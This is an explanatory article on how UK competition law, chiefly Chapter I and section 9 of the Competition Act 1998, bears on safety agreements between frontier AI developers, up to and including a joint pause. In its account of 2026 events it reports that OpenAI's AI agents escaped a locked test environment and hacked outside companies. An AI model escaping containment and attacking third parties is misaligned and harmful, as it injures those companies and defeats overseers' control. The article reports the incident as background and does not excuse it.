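# UK competition law and cooperation between AI developers on safety

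## What does UK competition law forbid, and why does that concern AI safety?

Most UK competition law is in the Competition Act 1998, which contains two prohibitions. Section 2, in Chapter I, prohibits businesses from making agreements that restrict competition in the UK, such as an agreement between rivals not to compete, unless the agreement is exempt or excluded. Chapter II prohibits a company that dominates its market from abusing its position. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's independent competition and consumer regulator, investigates suspected breaches and fines the companies responsible. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (CAT), a specialist court, hears claims for damages and appeals against the CMA's decisions.

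Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete hard with one another. Many people inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also think these companies must cooperate to control the risks of AI, by sharing research, adopting common safeguards or slowing down together. Such a "safety agreement" is still an agreement between competitors, and Chapter I applies to it as it would in any other industry. The leading cases involve other products (medicines, bananas, mobile phones), so applying them to AI requires inference for now.

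### The elements of the Chapter I prohibition

The prohibition binds "undertakings". The CMA's *Guidance on the application of the Chapter I prohibition* (2023) defines an undertaking as any person or body engaged in economic activity, whatever its legal status or source of funds. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its constitution, but it is still an undertaking because it sells access to its models. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one undertaking, so the prohibition doesn't apply to agreements between Google and Google DeepMind. Section 2 also covers decisions by an "association of undertakings", a body through which businesses of the same type represent their interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, may be one. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists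 its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Next, the undertakings must have coordinated. An agreement exists once two or more of them have expressed a common will to cooperate, even if they did not write it down or mean it to bind them. The Act also prohibits a "concerted practice", in which companies reach no agreement but knowingly cooperate in practice instead of facing the risks of competition. According to the CMA, a concerted practice requires contact between the companies, later conduct on the market, and a causal link between the two. In *T-Mobile Netherlands*, a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the EU Court of Justice presumed the causal link wherever the companies stayed active on the market after exchanging information, even if they had met only once.

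The strictest rules apply to coordination between competitors, including potential competitors. A company is a potential competitor if it has real and concrete possibilities of entering the market within a short time. Wanting to enter is not enough, but nobody has to prove that the company would have succeeded. In medicines cases that the CMA cites, companies counted as potential competitors before they had a licence or a finished product to sell. By the same reasoning, an AI laboratory with a large model in training and nothing on the market could be a potential competitor of OpenAI.

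Parliament recently changed the test for an agreement's effect on UK trade, which matters here because most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States. Until the end of 2024 Chapter I applied only to agreements that the parties implemented, or intended to implement, in the UK, and the CMA's 2023 guidance still describes that rule. Since 1 January 2025 section 2 has had two limbs. If the parties implement the agreement in the UK, or intend to, the agreement need only be one that may affect trade there. Otherwise, it must be likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect" on trade within the UK. If two Californian companies agreed in San Francisco to hold back a model that they would otherwise have sold to British customers, their lawyers could argue about which limb applies, but they would struggle to show that neither does.

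The agreement must also have as its object *or* its effect the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition, and most arguments about safety agreements will be about this requirement. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that the CMA need not prove its actual effect on the market. Price-fixing between rivals is the standard example. For a restriction by effect, the CMA has to show that competition was, or was likely to be, appreciably weaker than it would have been without the agreement. The two categories differ mainly in what the CMA must prove, and that difference can decide a case. To determine whether an agreement is a restriction by object, courts look at its terms, its aims and its economic and legal context. In *Cartes Bancaires* (2014), the EU Court of Justice said that the category should be kept for coordination that reveals a sufficient degree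 of harm in itself.

Section 2 gives examples of what the prohibition covers, including agreements to fix prices, share markets, or "limit or control production, markets, technical development or investment". The last example predates proposals to slow down AI but describes them quite precisely. An agreement can match an example on the list without being a restriction by object, because the list illustrates the whole prohibition and does not separate restrictions by object from restrictions by effect. But companies that agree to limit technical development would find it hard to argue that Chapter I is irrelevant to them.

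Leaving prices alone also does little to keep a safety agreement within the law. According to the CMA, Chapter I protects the structure of the market and "competition as such", as well as the immediate interests of consumers. And AI developers compete mostly on how good their models are and how soon they release them.

The last element is that the restriction must be appreciable, meaning more than trivial. An agreement between two small companies with a slight share of the market might escape the prohibition on this ground, but one among several of the leading frontier developers almost certainly would not. The CMA also assesses an agreement in its context, together with similar agreements that add to its effect, so developers could not rely on splitting a restriction into several two-party contracts to make it trivial.

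An agreement with all of these elements may still be lawful if it meets the four conditions of section 9: it must produce benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, impose only the restrictions needed to achieve them, and leave enough competition in the market.

### What happens to companies that break it

The CMA can fine an undertaking up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An undertaking is the whole economic unit, so the cap for Google DeepMind would probably be based on the turnover of the entire Alphabet group, most of which does not come from selling AI models. A group with an annual turnover of £100 billion could be fined up to £10 billion.

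Section 2(4) also makes a prohibited agreement void. This matters much more for a safety agreement than for an ordinary cartel, whose members do not plan to enforce their agreement in court. A developer that agrees to stop training its best model takes a large commercial risk in reliance on its rivals' promises, and if the agreement is void, it cannot sue a rival that secretly keeps training. If only some of the terms break the law and a court can remove them cleanly, the CMA accepts that the rest may remain enforceable.

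The third consequence is civil liability. Customers or competitors who lost money because of the infringement can claim damages without waiting for the CMA to act.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

Lawyers had discussed the problem for years before any frontier developer seriously proposed to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow or temporarily pause its work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, immediately pointed out that American antitrust law might prevent this. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

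An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed a week later. More than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Their reason was that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone (letter text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three US state laws on frontier AI went further and called on the laboratories themselves, in a letter, to work together on pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026).

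That month, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set out three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself immediately to the first step only. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination in the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that he had in mind the US government mediating safety talks between competitors or permitting them through a narrow antitrust waiver.

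Rival chief executives agreed surprisingly quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). They differed on the legal point. Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety (ABC News, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Four consumers promptly sued in California over the alleged agreement (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

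The waiver has not been granted. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' wider bid for an exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In November, Amodei (2026) turned to proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

All of this concerned American law. A US waiver would not bind the CMA, and developers that sell their models in Britain would still have to satisfy the 1998 Act. They could not ask the CMA for a similar waiver. Until 1 May 2004, the Act let a company request an individual exemption for a particular agreement. Since then, companies have had to judge for themselves whether their agreements meet the conditions of section 9.

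### Why a company may slow down on its own

Chapter I forbids coordination. It places no company under a duty to train a model, to release one, or to do either quickly. A developer that decides by itself to delay a release, to spend six more months on testing or to stop training altogether has made no agreement and taken part in no concerted practice, so the prohibition does not apply, however large the company and however much its customers wanted the product. OpenAI did something of the sort in July: Altman said that the hacking incident had forced it to pause its own training, according to Axios. Anthropic's unilateral commitment to outside evaluators is another example. (Chapter II does govern the unilateral conduct of dominant companies, but it is aimed at abuse, and delaying one's own product to make it safer is a long way from that.)

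Under European case law, which UK courts still draw on, a company may also adapt intelligently to what its rivals do or what it expects them to do, as long as it makes the decision itself and has no contact with them that removes uncertainty about what they will do next. So if Anthropic delays a model and Google reads the news and independently decides to delay one too, their parallel delays are lawful. A public promise to pause if others pause is riskier, because rivals may read it as an invitation to coordinate.

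A developer can lawfully pause on its own, but developers consider this the least useful course. In a passage that Felstead quotes, Anthropic's institute wrote that a pause by one laboratory would change little except who leads the race. Felstead points out that, under US law, the commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection that would make a joint pause hold would also prove that an agreement exists. The same problem arises under UK law.

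### Four model agreements

"Cooperation on safety" covers arrangements that the law treats very differently. Four simplified ones, all between leading frontier developers, will serve as test cases:

- **Agreement A**: joint research on methods for testing models.
- **Agreement B**: a confidential exchange of reports on incidents and vulnerabilities.
- **Agreement C**: a common safety standard that each developer must meet before it releases a model.
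- **Agreement D**: a joint pause in training or release, or a capability cap, meaning a promise not to build or release models above a stated level of ability.

In each case, the parties are undertakings that compete with one another, and an effect on UK trade is likely. The doubt is about whether the other parts of the legal test are met.

For **Agreement A**, the question is whether it restricts competition at all. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and it is hard to see what competition was lost. The CMA's short guide *Collaborating with other businesses* (2025) lists research and development among the common types of collaboration and says that many collaborations raise no concerns. Still, the answer depends on the terms. If the partners promised not to pursue rival testing methods, they would be limiting technical development. This could matter in practice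 because Amodei says Anthropic aims to make AI companies compete on safety, and companies that compete on safety could also agree to stop.

**Agreement B** might be a concerted practice. The Frontier Model Forum announced an arrangement for sharing information between its members in March 2025, though Felstead found very few public details of how it works. A report that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards helps the recipients repair their own models and reveals almost nothing about anyone's commercial plans. A report that an unreleased model has failed a dangerous-capability test may also reveal what the developer is building, how good it is and that the launch will be late. A rival that learns this can compete less hard. Both reports have the same purpose, but their content determines whether the exchange is harmless or replaces independent decisions with cooperation.

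For **Agreement C**, the uncertain element is its effect on competition. The developers clearly limit their own freedom to release models, but a standard that any competent company can meet may leave competition as strong as before. The danger is that companies outside the agreement may be unable to meet the standard. The CMA's guidance includes a worked example on standards that competitors cannot satisfy. An AI version could be a test that costs tens of millions of pounds to run, designed by the companies that can afford it. The parties could also restrict competition by agreeing to do no more than the standard requires. If they adopted the standard through the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum's decision could itself fall under section 2.

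**Agreement D** leaves the fewest elements of the prohibition in doubt. The companies are competitors, and they agree to limit production or technical development, which is almost the wording of section 2(2)(b). It is uncertain whether a court would call the agreement a restriction by object or require proof of its effects. The CMA's 2025 guide lists research, information exchange and standard-setting among common collaborations, which gives A, B and C each a recognised category, but it has no category for an agreement to stop. Felstead thinks that under US law a formal pause risks automatic condemnation as a restriction of output, with no inquiry into its justification. UK law leaves more room for justification, because even a restriction by object can in principle qualify for exemption under section 9.

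Real proposals will mix these types. Amodei's second step joins common standards to limits on the rate of progress, so it combines C and D. Developers could help protect the standard by drafting it to stand without the limit, because if the limit proved unlawful, the standard would survive only if a court could separate the two.

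## When does section 9 exempt an agreement, and has Brexit changed the test?

Section 9 exempts an agreement that Chapter I would otherwise prohibit if the agreement meets four conditions:

1. It contributes to "improving production or distribution" or to "promoting technical or economic progress".
2. It allows consumers a fair share of the resulting benefit.
3. It imposes no restrictions on the parties that are not indispensable to those objectives.
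4. It does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement must meet all four, so a huge benefit cannot make up for a restriction that the parties could have done without. The list does not mention safety. Developers would have to present a safer model as a better product or as technical progress, which should not be hard. Proving the rest is harder. (An agreement can also be exempt because it fits a block exemption, an order covering a whole category of agreements, but no such order exists for safety agreements.)

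Section 9(2) puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the exemption. The CMA, or a customer suing for damages, must first prove that the agreement restricts competition. The developers must then prove that it meets all four conditions. If they fail to prove even one, the agreement is void, even if they honestly believed it was lawful.

They also have to form that belief without an official ruling. Until 2004, the original *Competition Act 1998* let companies notify an agreement to the Office of Fair Trading, the CMA's predecessor, and ask whether it was lawful. The Office could not fine a company for the period between the notification and the answer, and a favourable answer usually protected the company from fines afterwards. This procedure would have suited a new kind of agreement between AI developers. Companies now learn whether their own assessment was right only if somebody challenges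 it. AI developers would probably have to reassess their agreements often, because a restriction that is indispensable now may be unnecessary within a year if better tests appear.

### What the courts accept as proof

The leading authority on evidence is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Visa Europe Services LLC and others* (2020), better known as *Sainsbury's v Mastercard*. The case concerned the "interchange fee" that a shop's bank pays to the customer's bank on each card transaction and recovers from the shop. Visa and Mastercard set default levels for this fee, which made up about 90% of what shops paid for card services during most of the period in dispute. The court held unanimously that the arrangement restricted competition because it set a minimum price that shops could not negotiate down.

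Visa and Mastercard argued that the fees were exempt anyway. They said the fees paid for rewards and other incentives to use cards, and that card payments benefited shops as well as shoppers. They complained that the Court of Appeal had demanded a higher standard of proof than the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities. The UK Supreme Court thought the issue was instead what kind of evidence could meet the ordinary standard, and that this exemption required "cogent empirical evidence".

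The card schemes could not rely on economic theory alone, as Slaughter and May's *Order almost restored* explains. A plausible theory about incentives could supply a hypothesis, but the schemes needed data to show that it was true. According to One Essex Court's *Supreme Court clarity on interchange fees is very good news for merchants*, they had to prove that the fees caused banks to do things they would not otherwise have done, and that those things increased card use or made existing card payments more efficient.

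Slides from the Competition Law Association record that the schemes also had to show why the particular level of fee was necessary, not merely why some fee was. On fair share, Visa wanted to count the benefits to cardholders against the costs to shops. The court refused because shops and cardholders were customers in different markets, and the consumers in the market where the restriction caused harm had to receive the fair share themselves.

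The litigation also shows how risky self-assessment can be. One High Court judge thought that Mastercard's card fees were exempt, and another thought that Visa's similar fees would not have been. The appeal courts then decided that Mastercard's defence should have failed, and the Supreme Court refused to let Mastercard reargue the point against Asda, Argos and Morrisons. If specialist judges could disagree about a payment system with years of transaction data, an AI developer's lawyers could give little assurance that a new safety standard would be exempt.

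### What Brexit changed

Until the end of 2020, an agreement in a category exempted by an EU regulation was also exempt from Chapter I, an arrangement known as "parallel exemption". Section 10 now covers only seven named EU regulations, which the UK kept as domestic law and which ministers can change or revoke. If the European Commission created a new exemption for AI safety agreements, it would protect developers from EU competition law but not from UK competition law.

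Brexit also changed how far UK courts must follow EU judgments. The old section 60, *Principles to be applied in determining questions* (2005 version), required courts to avoid inconsistency with EU case law so far as they could, including future judgments of the EU Court. *The Competition (Amendment etc.) (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* replaced it with section 60A. Under section 60A, courts and the CMA must still avoid inconsistency with EU case law, but only as it stood at the end of 2020. They must also "have regard to" European Commission decisions and statements from before that date, unless the Commission has withdrawn them.

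A court or the CMA may depart from the old EU case law if it thinks this appropriate in the light of one or more of the following:

- differences between the UK provisions and the corresponding EU ones
- differences between UK and EU markets
- developments in forms of economic activity since the EU Court laid down the principle
- generally accepted principles of competition analysis
- a judgment that the EU Court has given since the end of 2020
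- the particular circumstances of the case.

These grounds are broad. Developers could invoke the third because frontier AI hardly existed as a business when the EU Court decided most of the leading cases. Almost anyone can invoke the last. A claimant could also use these grounds to argue for a stricter rule.

However, the list is of limited use to developers because it releases a court only from its duty to follow EU law. Lower courts must still follow binding UK precedent, which takes priority over consistency with EU law under the express terms of section 60A. *Sainsbury's v Mastercard* is such a precedent. Although the Supreme Court drew on EU law in deciding it, the decision binds the CAT, the High Court and the Court of Appeal. The requirement for empirical evidence and the rule that the benefit must reach consumers in the same market have therefore survived Brexit. Only the Supreme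 Court or Parliament could remove them, although a lower court could distinguish the case on its facts.

### How the courts have used their new freedom

The main recent dispute about new EU judgments concerned section 6 of the European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018, not section 60A. About 2,000 merchants were suing Visa and Mastercard over interchange fees, and some of their claims were old enough to be out of time. The EU Court had ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the limitation period for a damages claim starts only when the infringement stops, which would have put those claims in time.

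The CAT declined to follow the first of these rulings in July 2023. Hausfeld's *Tribunal issues first ruling on the interpretation of Brexit legislation* describes this as the CAT's first application of the withdrawal legislation to competition claims. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. According to Blackstone Chambers' summary of the judgment, the 2024 EU ruling departed significantly from earlier EU case law, and applying it to events from before Brexit would have been inappropriate. The Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in May 2025 because, according to its entry for *The Umbrella Interchange Fee Claimants v The Umbrella Interchange Fee Defendants*, the facts raised no point of general public importance that it ought to consider "at this time".

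The two systems therefore diverged because EU law changed while UK law stayed the same. This may be the most common way for this to happen, since it doesn't require a UK judge to reject anything.

UK and EU competition law still have much in common, as the Court of Appeal showed in May 2026 in *Deckers UK Limited v Up & Running (UK) Limited* (Lord Justice Green, 2026). A supplier of running shoes had cut off a retailer for selling surplus stock on an anonymous discount website. The CAT found a restriction by object, largely because the supplier wanted to limit discounting. The Court of Appeal overturned that finding. It kept the threshold used in EU law, a "sufficient degree of harm" to competition, and held that a restrictive purpose alone could not meet it. A court must also examine the content of the restriction and its legal and economic context.

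According to *Deckers v Up & Running* (2026), a commentary on the barristers' blog Competition Bulletin, the judges reviewed the EU cases in detail. They also considered the EU Court's post-Brexit *Superleague* judgment and decided that its reasoning did not make every broad contractual power a restriction by object. UK judges evidently still consider new EU judgments, but decide for themselves what to take from them.

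In *Deckers*, the supplier did not claim an individual exemption under section 9. It argued that its conduct was not a restriction by object and that a block exemption covered it in any case. Developers with a well-designed safety standard might also do best to begin by disputing that the standard restricts competition, because their opponent has the burden of proof on that point.

### Where UK and EU law differ now

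Section 9 and Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union are worded almost identically and set the same four conditions. The UK Supreme Court treated section 9 as the domestic equivalent of Article 101(3). The Treaty refers to the production or distribution "of goods" and section 9 omits "of goods", but this makes little practical difference. The two systems differ more in their other provisions, because each has its own block exemptions and Chapter I has its own test for effects on UK trade.

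Guidance has diverged more. The CMA published its guidance on agreements between competitors in August 2023, a few weeks after the European Commission issued new guidelines. Many of the headings are the same, and the CMA considers benefits, indispensability, consumers' share and remaining competition for each type of agreement. But section 60A doesn't require the CMA to consider the Commission's 2023 guidelines, because they were issued too late for it to cover them. The CMA has also taken a wider view of consumers' fair share of the benefits for agreements on climate change.

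If a developer operates in both the UK and the EU, authorities in each can now investigate the same agreement, and an exemption in one system does not bind the other. The UK and the EU signed an agreement on cooperation in competition cases on 25 February 2026. VBB's *EU-UK Competition Cooperation Agreement signed* (2026) describes it as a rather technical text that formalises how the authorities work together. The cooperation agreement may make parallel investigations smoother, but it does not restore parallel exemptions.

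### Agreement C under the four conditions

Suppose that under Agreement C, the common safety standard, the leading developers promise not to release a new frontier model until an independent laboratory has tested it for sixty days. The laboratory must confirm that the model gives no substantial help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. Suppose also that someone has proved that the agreement restricts competition, because customers would otherwise have had better models two months earlier. No authority has decided such a case, so what follows is an inference from the general rules.

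**Benefits.** The developers could claim that models released under the standard are safer for users, and that business customers need to pay for less testing of their own. By analogy with the card cases, they would have to prove that the standard made them do something they would not otherwise have done, and that this extra work reduced harm. The first point is difficult to prove because frontier developers already test their models before release. If Anthropic would have spent fifty days on similar tests anyway, the agreement has added only ten days.

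Useful evidence would include a list of dangerous faults that the developer's own tests missed and the independent laboratory then found, and a comparison of misuse reports for models released before and after the standard took effect. OpenAI's hacking incident of July 2026 shows that serious failures happen, but it is not good evidence for a standard that applies only at release, which would not have stopped an incident that began during testing.

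**Fair share.** Consumers who buy or use the models lose from the delay, so they would have to end up no worse off overall. If a British company pays for a model and suffers fewer security failures as a result, that benefit can count. The benefit to a hospital that buys no AI but avoids an attack planned with AI probably cannot, on the reasoning in *Sainsbury's*, even though preventing such attacks may be the best reason for having the standard. Developers could reply that so many people use AI that their customers and the general public are largely the same. In the card litigation, the Court of Appeal left open such an argument where the two groups were substantially the same, but the Supreme Court reached its decision by different reasoning, and it is uncertain how far the argument is still available.

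The **indispensability** condition would probably cause the most argument. An opponent would point to milder arrangements. The developers could publish the tests and let each company decide whether to use them. They could each promise publicly to pass the tests, without a contract, or let the laboratory publish the results so that customers could choose. The opponent could also cite OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators as evidence that companies can raise standards without binding one another.

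The best answer is that companies break voluntary promises when keeping them becomes expensive. A company that waits sixty days while its rival waits ten may lose customers, so each has a reason to cut its testing short. This is plausible, and "Pacing the Frontier" makes much the same point about competitive pressure. After *Sainsbury's*, the argument would still need evidence, such as internal documents showing that a developer had shortened its tests because a rival was about to launch.

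The developers would have to defend the details too. If the laboratory finds nearly every serious fault within thirty days, a sixty-day wait is not indispensable. They would not need to tell each other their launch dates, since the laboratory could keep those confidential. A clause forbidding developers to exceed the standard would be indefensible, because it would make the models less safe.

**Remaining competition.** The parties could still compete on price, capability and how quickly they get a model ready for testing, and they could exceed the safety standard. Agreement C should therefore pass, provided that newcomers can get a place at the laboratory at a reasonable cost. It would be less likely to pass if every leading developer joined and the testing queue in effect set everyone's release date.

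This is in some tension with the first condition, because a standard reduces risk most when every capable developer follows it, but competition is safest when some don't. The developers would do best to invite everyone to join while leaving as much as possible for them to compete over.

### Why a rare catastrophe is hard to prove

Agreement C has a reasonable chance of exemption if its claimed benefits can be counted, such as fewer hacking incidents. But many of those who want common safeguards are seeking a different benefit, a slightly lower chance of a disaster that has never happened.

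The law does not obviously rule this out. The developers would have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the standard reduces the risk of a catastrophe by enough to outweigh its costs to consumers. They would not have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. Suppose the sixty-day delay costs UK customers £200 million a year and a catastrophe would cost them £1 trillion. The standard would then break even if it lowered the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.02 percentage points, for example from 0.10% to 0.08%.

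No record of events could confirm a change that small. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is 99.0% if the annual risk is 10 in 10,000, and 99.2% if the standard has cut that risk to 8 in 10,000. A court could therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a catastrophe about whether the standard works. Even to show with 95% confidence that the annual risk is below 1 in 1,000, the developers would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout, which in AI it certainly would not.

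Customers can easily document the costs with invoices and lost contracts, while the developers can support the benefit mainly with modelling and expert estimates. Visa and Mastercard had far better data when they lost their arguments for exemption.

Judges also have a good reason to be strict. If the parties could choose the size of the catastrophe, the arithmetic above would justify almost any agreement. With a loss of £100 trillion instead of £1 trillion, reducing its probability by 1 in 500,000 would be enough. Companies that wanted to avoid competing would soon learn to describe their agreements as insurance against disaster. But a rule that accepts only what people can quantify will tend to ignore the largest risks, which safety agreements exist to prevent, until one of them has happened.

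A court might find a middle ground by asking what evidence the subject allows. *Sainsbury's* does not require past catastrophes as proof of a risk of catastrophe. Developers could measure earlier steps towards one: how often a model gives usable help with a dangerous task, how often its safeguards fail under attack, and how many such failures the standard catches before release. These are empirical facts, and the developers could compare them with and without the standard. The inference from fewer failures to a lower risk of catastrophe would still rest on expert judgment, and a court might reject it as theory. But the measurements could at least prove the first causal link, from the standard to fewer failures, if developers started recording them before the agreement took effect.

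## What joint research, standards and information sharing are already allowed?

Developers do not have to prove the benefits of every safety agreement. Some agreements do not restrict competition, and others fit a block exemption, which means the parties need not prove each of the section 9 conditions. The CMA's 2023 guidance on agreements between competitors covers both cases for joint research, information exchange and standards. Its worked examples come from industries such as car parts and pesticides, so applying them to Agreements A, B and C takes some inference.

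In 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield assessed fourteen forms of cooperation between AI developers under EU law. Their conclusions about the general EU prohibition should largely carry over to the UK, where the rules remain similar. Those that rely on the EU's block exemption for research carry over less well, because the UK has since replaced the 2010 EU regulation then in force with an order that adds a condition about rival research.

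### Agreement A: joint research

That order is the *Competition Act 1998 (Research and Development Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2022*, which took effect in January 2023 and expires at the end of 2035. The *Competition Act 1998 (Technology Transfer Agreements Block Exemption) Order 2026* amended it in May 2026 but did not change the conditions described here.

Pure safety research fits easily within the order's definition of research, which covers theoretical analysis, systematic study, experiments, technical testing of products, and work to acquire know-how about existing or new technologies. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) is technical testing, and research into what happens inside a model is systematic study. The partners don't need a product in mind, because the order also covers an "R&D cluster", meaning research towards an aim that can't yet be defined as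 a specific product or technology. Learning to detect when a model is deceiving its users could be such an aim. The partners must do the research jointly, by forming a team, hiring a third party or dividing the work. A promise about what to do with the results, such as withholding any model that fails a test, is not research.

**Access to results.** Every partner must get the final results as soon as reasonably practicable, both for further research and for use in its own products. Partners may charge one another for access, but not so much that they effectively prevent it. They need not publish anything, which helps if the results would show criminals how to defeat a safeguard. But they could not restrict such results to one or two partners.

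The rule on existing know-how is more awkward. If the partners plan to use the results separately, each must share with the others any know-how it already has that is indispensable for using them. Suppose Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop a monitoring method that works only on models trained by a technique that Anthropic keeps secret. Anthropic would have to let Google DeepMind use the technique, though it could charge a fee. Partners can avoid this by working on methods that work on any developer's models.

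**Market share.** If the partners already sell competing products that the research could improve or replace, their combined share of the market for those products must not exceed 25% when they sign the agreement. It is unclear which market counts for safety research. It could be the market for safety tests, in which many developers sell nothing, or the market for AI models, since better tests arguably improve the models. If it is the market for AI models, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed 25% between them, and the order would not cover their joint research.

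**Rival research.** A different limit applies if the partners compete in research towards the same broad aim, or towards a product so new that it would create its own market. When they sign, there must be at least three comparable rival research efforts, counting any that outsiders could start independently. The purpose is to stop the only companies capable of an innovation from pooling their efforts.

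If six companies can do a certain kind of research on frontier models, the exemption allows two or three of them to work together, because at least three remain outside. A partnership of four leaves only two outsiders, so it doesn't qualify unless another body, such as a start-up or a university, could do the same research. A project that all six join leaves none. The exemption therefore suits small partnerships better than the industry-wide projects that many safety researchers would prefer.

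The number of outsiders also depends on the research. Many bodies can test models that are already on sale, but perhaps only the developers can study the internal workings of the largest models. According to the CMA, the partners may rely on evidence such as an outsider's funding, staff, know-how, earlier projects and ability to exploit the results in the UK. The exemption can still apply if they cannot show one of these. Overlapping partnerships make it harder to reach the required number. If OpenAI works with Anthropic on one project and with Google on another that has the same aim, neither project counts as a rival to the other.

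This rule departs from the EU regulation that the UK inherited, which set no minimum number of rival research efforts. It applies only to agreements made since the start of 2024. The CMA had, however, recommended keeping the new orders similar to the inherited EU rules, to reduce costs for businesses active in both places, according to DWF's *New UK horizontal block exemption orders come into force*. The EU's replacement, Regulation 2023/1066, has no fixed minimum either, but the European Commission can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that substantially restricts competition in innovation. Four of the six developers might therefore have an exemption in the EU, at least until the Commission withdrew it, and none in the UK.

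The exemption lasts as long as the research. If the partners also exploit the results together, for example by selling a testing service, the exemption continues for seven years after the product first reaches the UK market. After that, it continues only while their combined market share is 25% or less. If their share later rises above 25%, the exemption continues for two more years.

Certain terms, known as hardcore restrictions, remove the exemption from the whole agreement. They include terms that fix prices or limit output or sales, with some exceptions for joint exploitation, and terms that stop a partner from doing research in unconnected fields, or in the same field after the project ends. A promise not to run competing research during the project does not remove the exemption.

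Safety agreements are more likely to break the rule on limiting output than any other. If two developers together design a test for biological-weapons risk and promise not to release models that fail it, they could lose the exemption for both the research and the promise. Moving the promise to a separate contract may not help, because the UK Government's order also covers restrictions that work in combination with other factors the partners control.

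### When joint research falls outside the order

Research that does not meet the conditions of the order may still be lawful, and this matters more for Agreement A than the exemption does. The CMA considers that cooperation on basic research generally does not restrict competition. It defines basic research as work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena and observable facts, which covers much of the research into how neural networks represent information. Joint applied research also rarely restricts competition if each partner uses the results independently, unless it appreciably weakens competition in innovation.

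Joint research also does not reduce competition if the partners could not have done it separately. OpenAI cannot examine an unreleased Anthropic model without Anthropic's help, so when the two companies test each other's models, they produce research that would not otherwise exist.

Two of the CMA's worked examples illustrate when joint research is likely to be lawful and when it is not. In the first, two makers of vehicle components combine their research on improving a part. Their combined market share is 35%, too high for the block exemption, but three other significant manufacturers remain, new versions appear every year, and the partners keep selling separately. The CMA thinks the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition appreciably. In the second, the only two companies in the world developing a new electronic component are each about 18 months from launch. They agree to finish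 one prototype and abandon the other, which would bring the component to market in under a year. The CMA thinks this agreement is probably unlawful, because the earlier launch would not make up for losing one of the products and the competition between the two companies.

Agreement A looks much more like the vehicle parts, as long as nobody gives up a research programme. If, under the agreement, OpenAI closed its own work on detecting deception because Anthropic's method looked more promising, that would resemble the abandoned prototype. It might also be bad for safety, since a flaw in the one remaining method would affect everyone. A research agreement that served mainly as a cover for delaying products or limiting technical development would be worse still, because it would be a restriction by object.

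A broad declaration of intent is safer. In another CMA example, three leading renewable energy companies sign a memorandum that sets out a common research agenda and general terms but leaves each project to a later contract. The memorandum does not restrict competition, but the companies must assess each later contract separately. AI developers could start with a similar memorandum.

### Specialisation and licensing

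Two other block exemptions do little for frontier developers. The Specialisation Agreements Block Exemption Order, also from 2022, covers agreements under which one company wholly or partly stops making a product and buys it from another, or several companies make it together. Because "product" includes services, two developers could in principle prepare a testing service jointly, subject to a limit on market share. The order would not cover a joint pause because, according to the CMA, a company that stops production under a specialisation agreement must buy the product from another party that continues to make it, and in a joint pause all the parties would stop.

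The 2026 technology transfer order covers licences that let one company use another's technology in a product. For example, a developer might license a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons. If the two companies are competitors, the order applies only if their combined share of the market for the resulting products is no more than 20%. Two leading developers would probably exceed that limit. They could still license the filter, but they would have to assess whether that particular licence complies with competition law.

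### Agreement B: reports on incidents and vulnerabilities

Exchanging information is often harmless and sometimes good for consumers. It becomes a problem when the information is "competitively sensitive", by which the CMA means that it reduces uncertainty about the market or could influence a rival's competitive strategy. Prices are the usual example, but authorities and courts have also found restrictions by object in exchanges about future production capacity, future commercial strategy and parts of a potential entrant's launch plans. The case about launch plans was *Lexon v CMA*, which the CAT decided in 2021 and which concerned the antidepressant nortriptyline.

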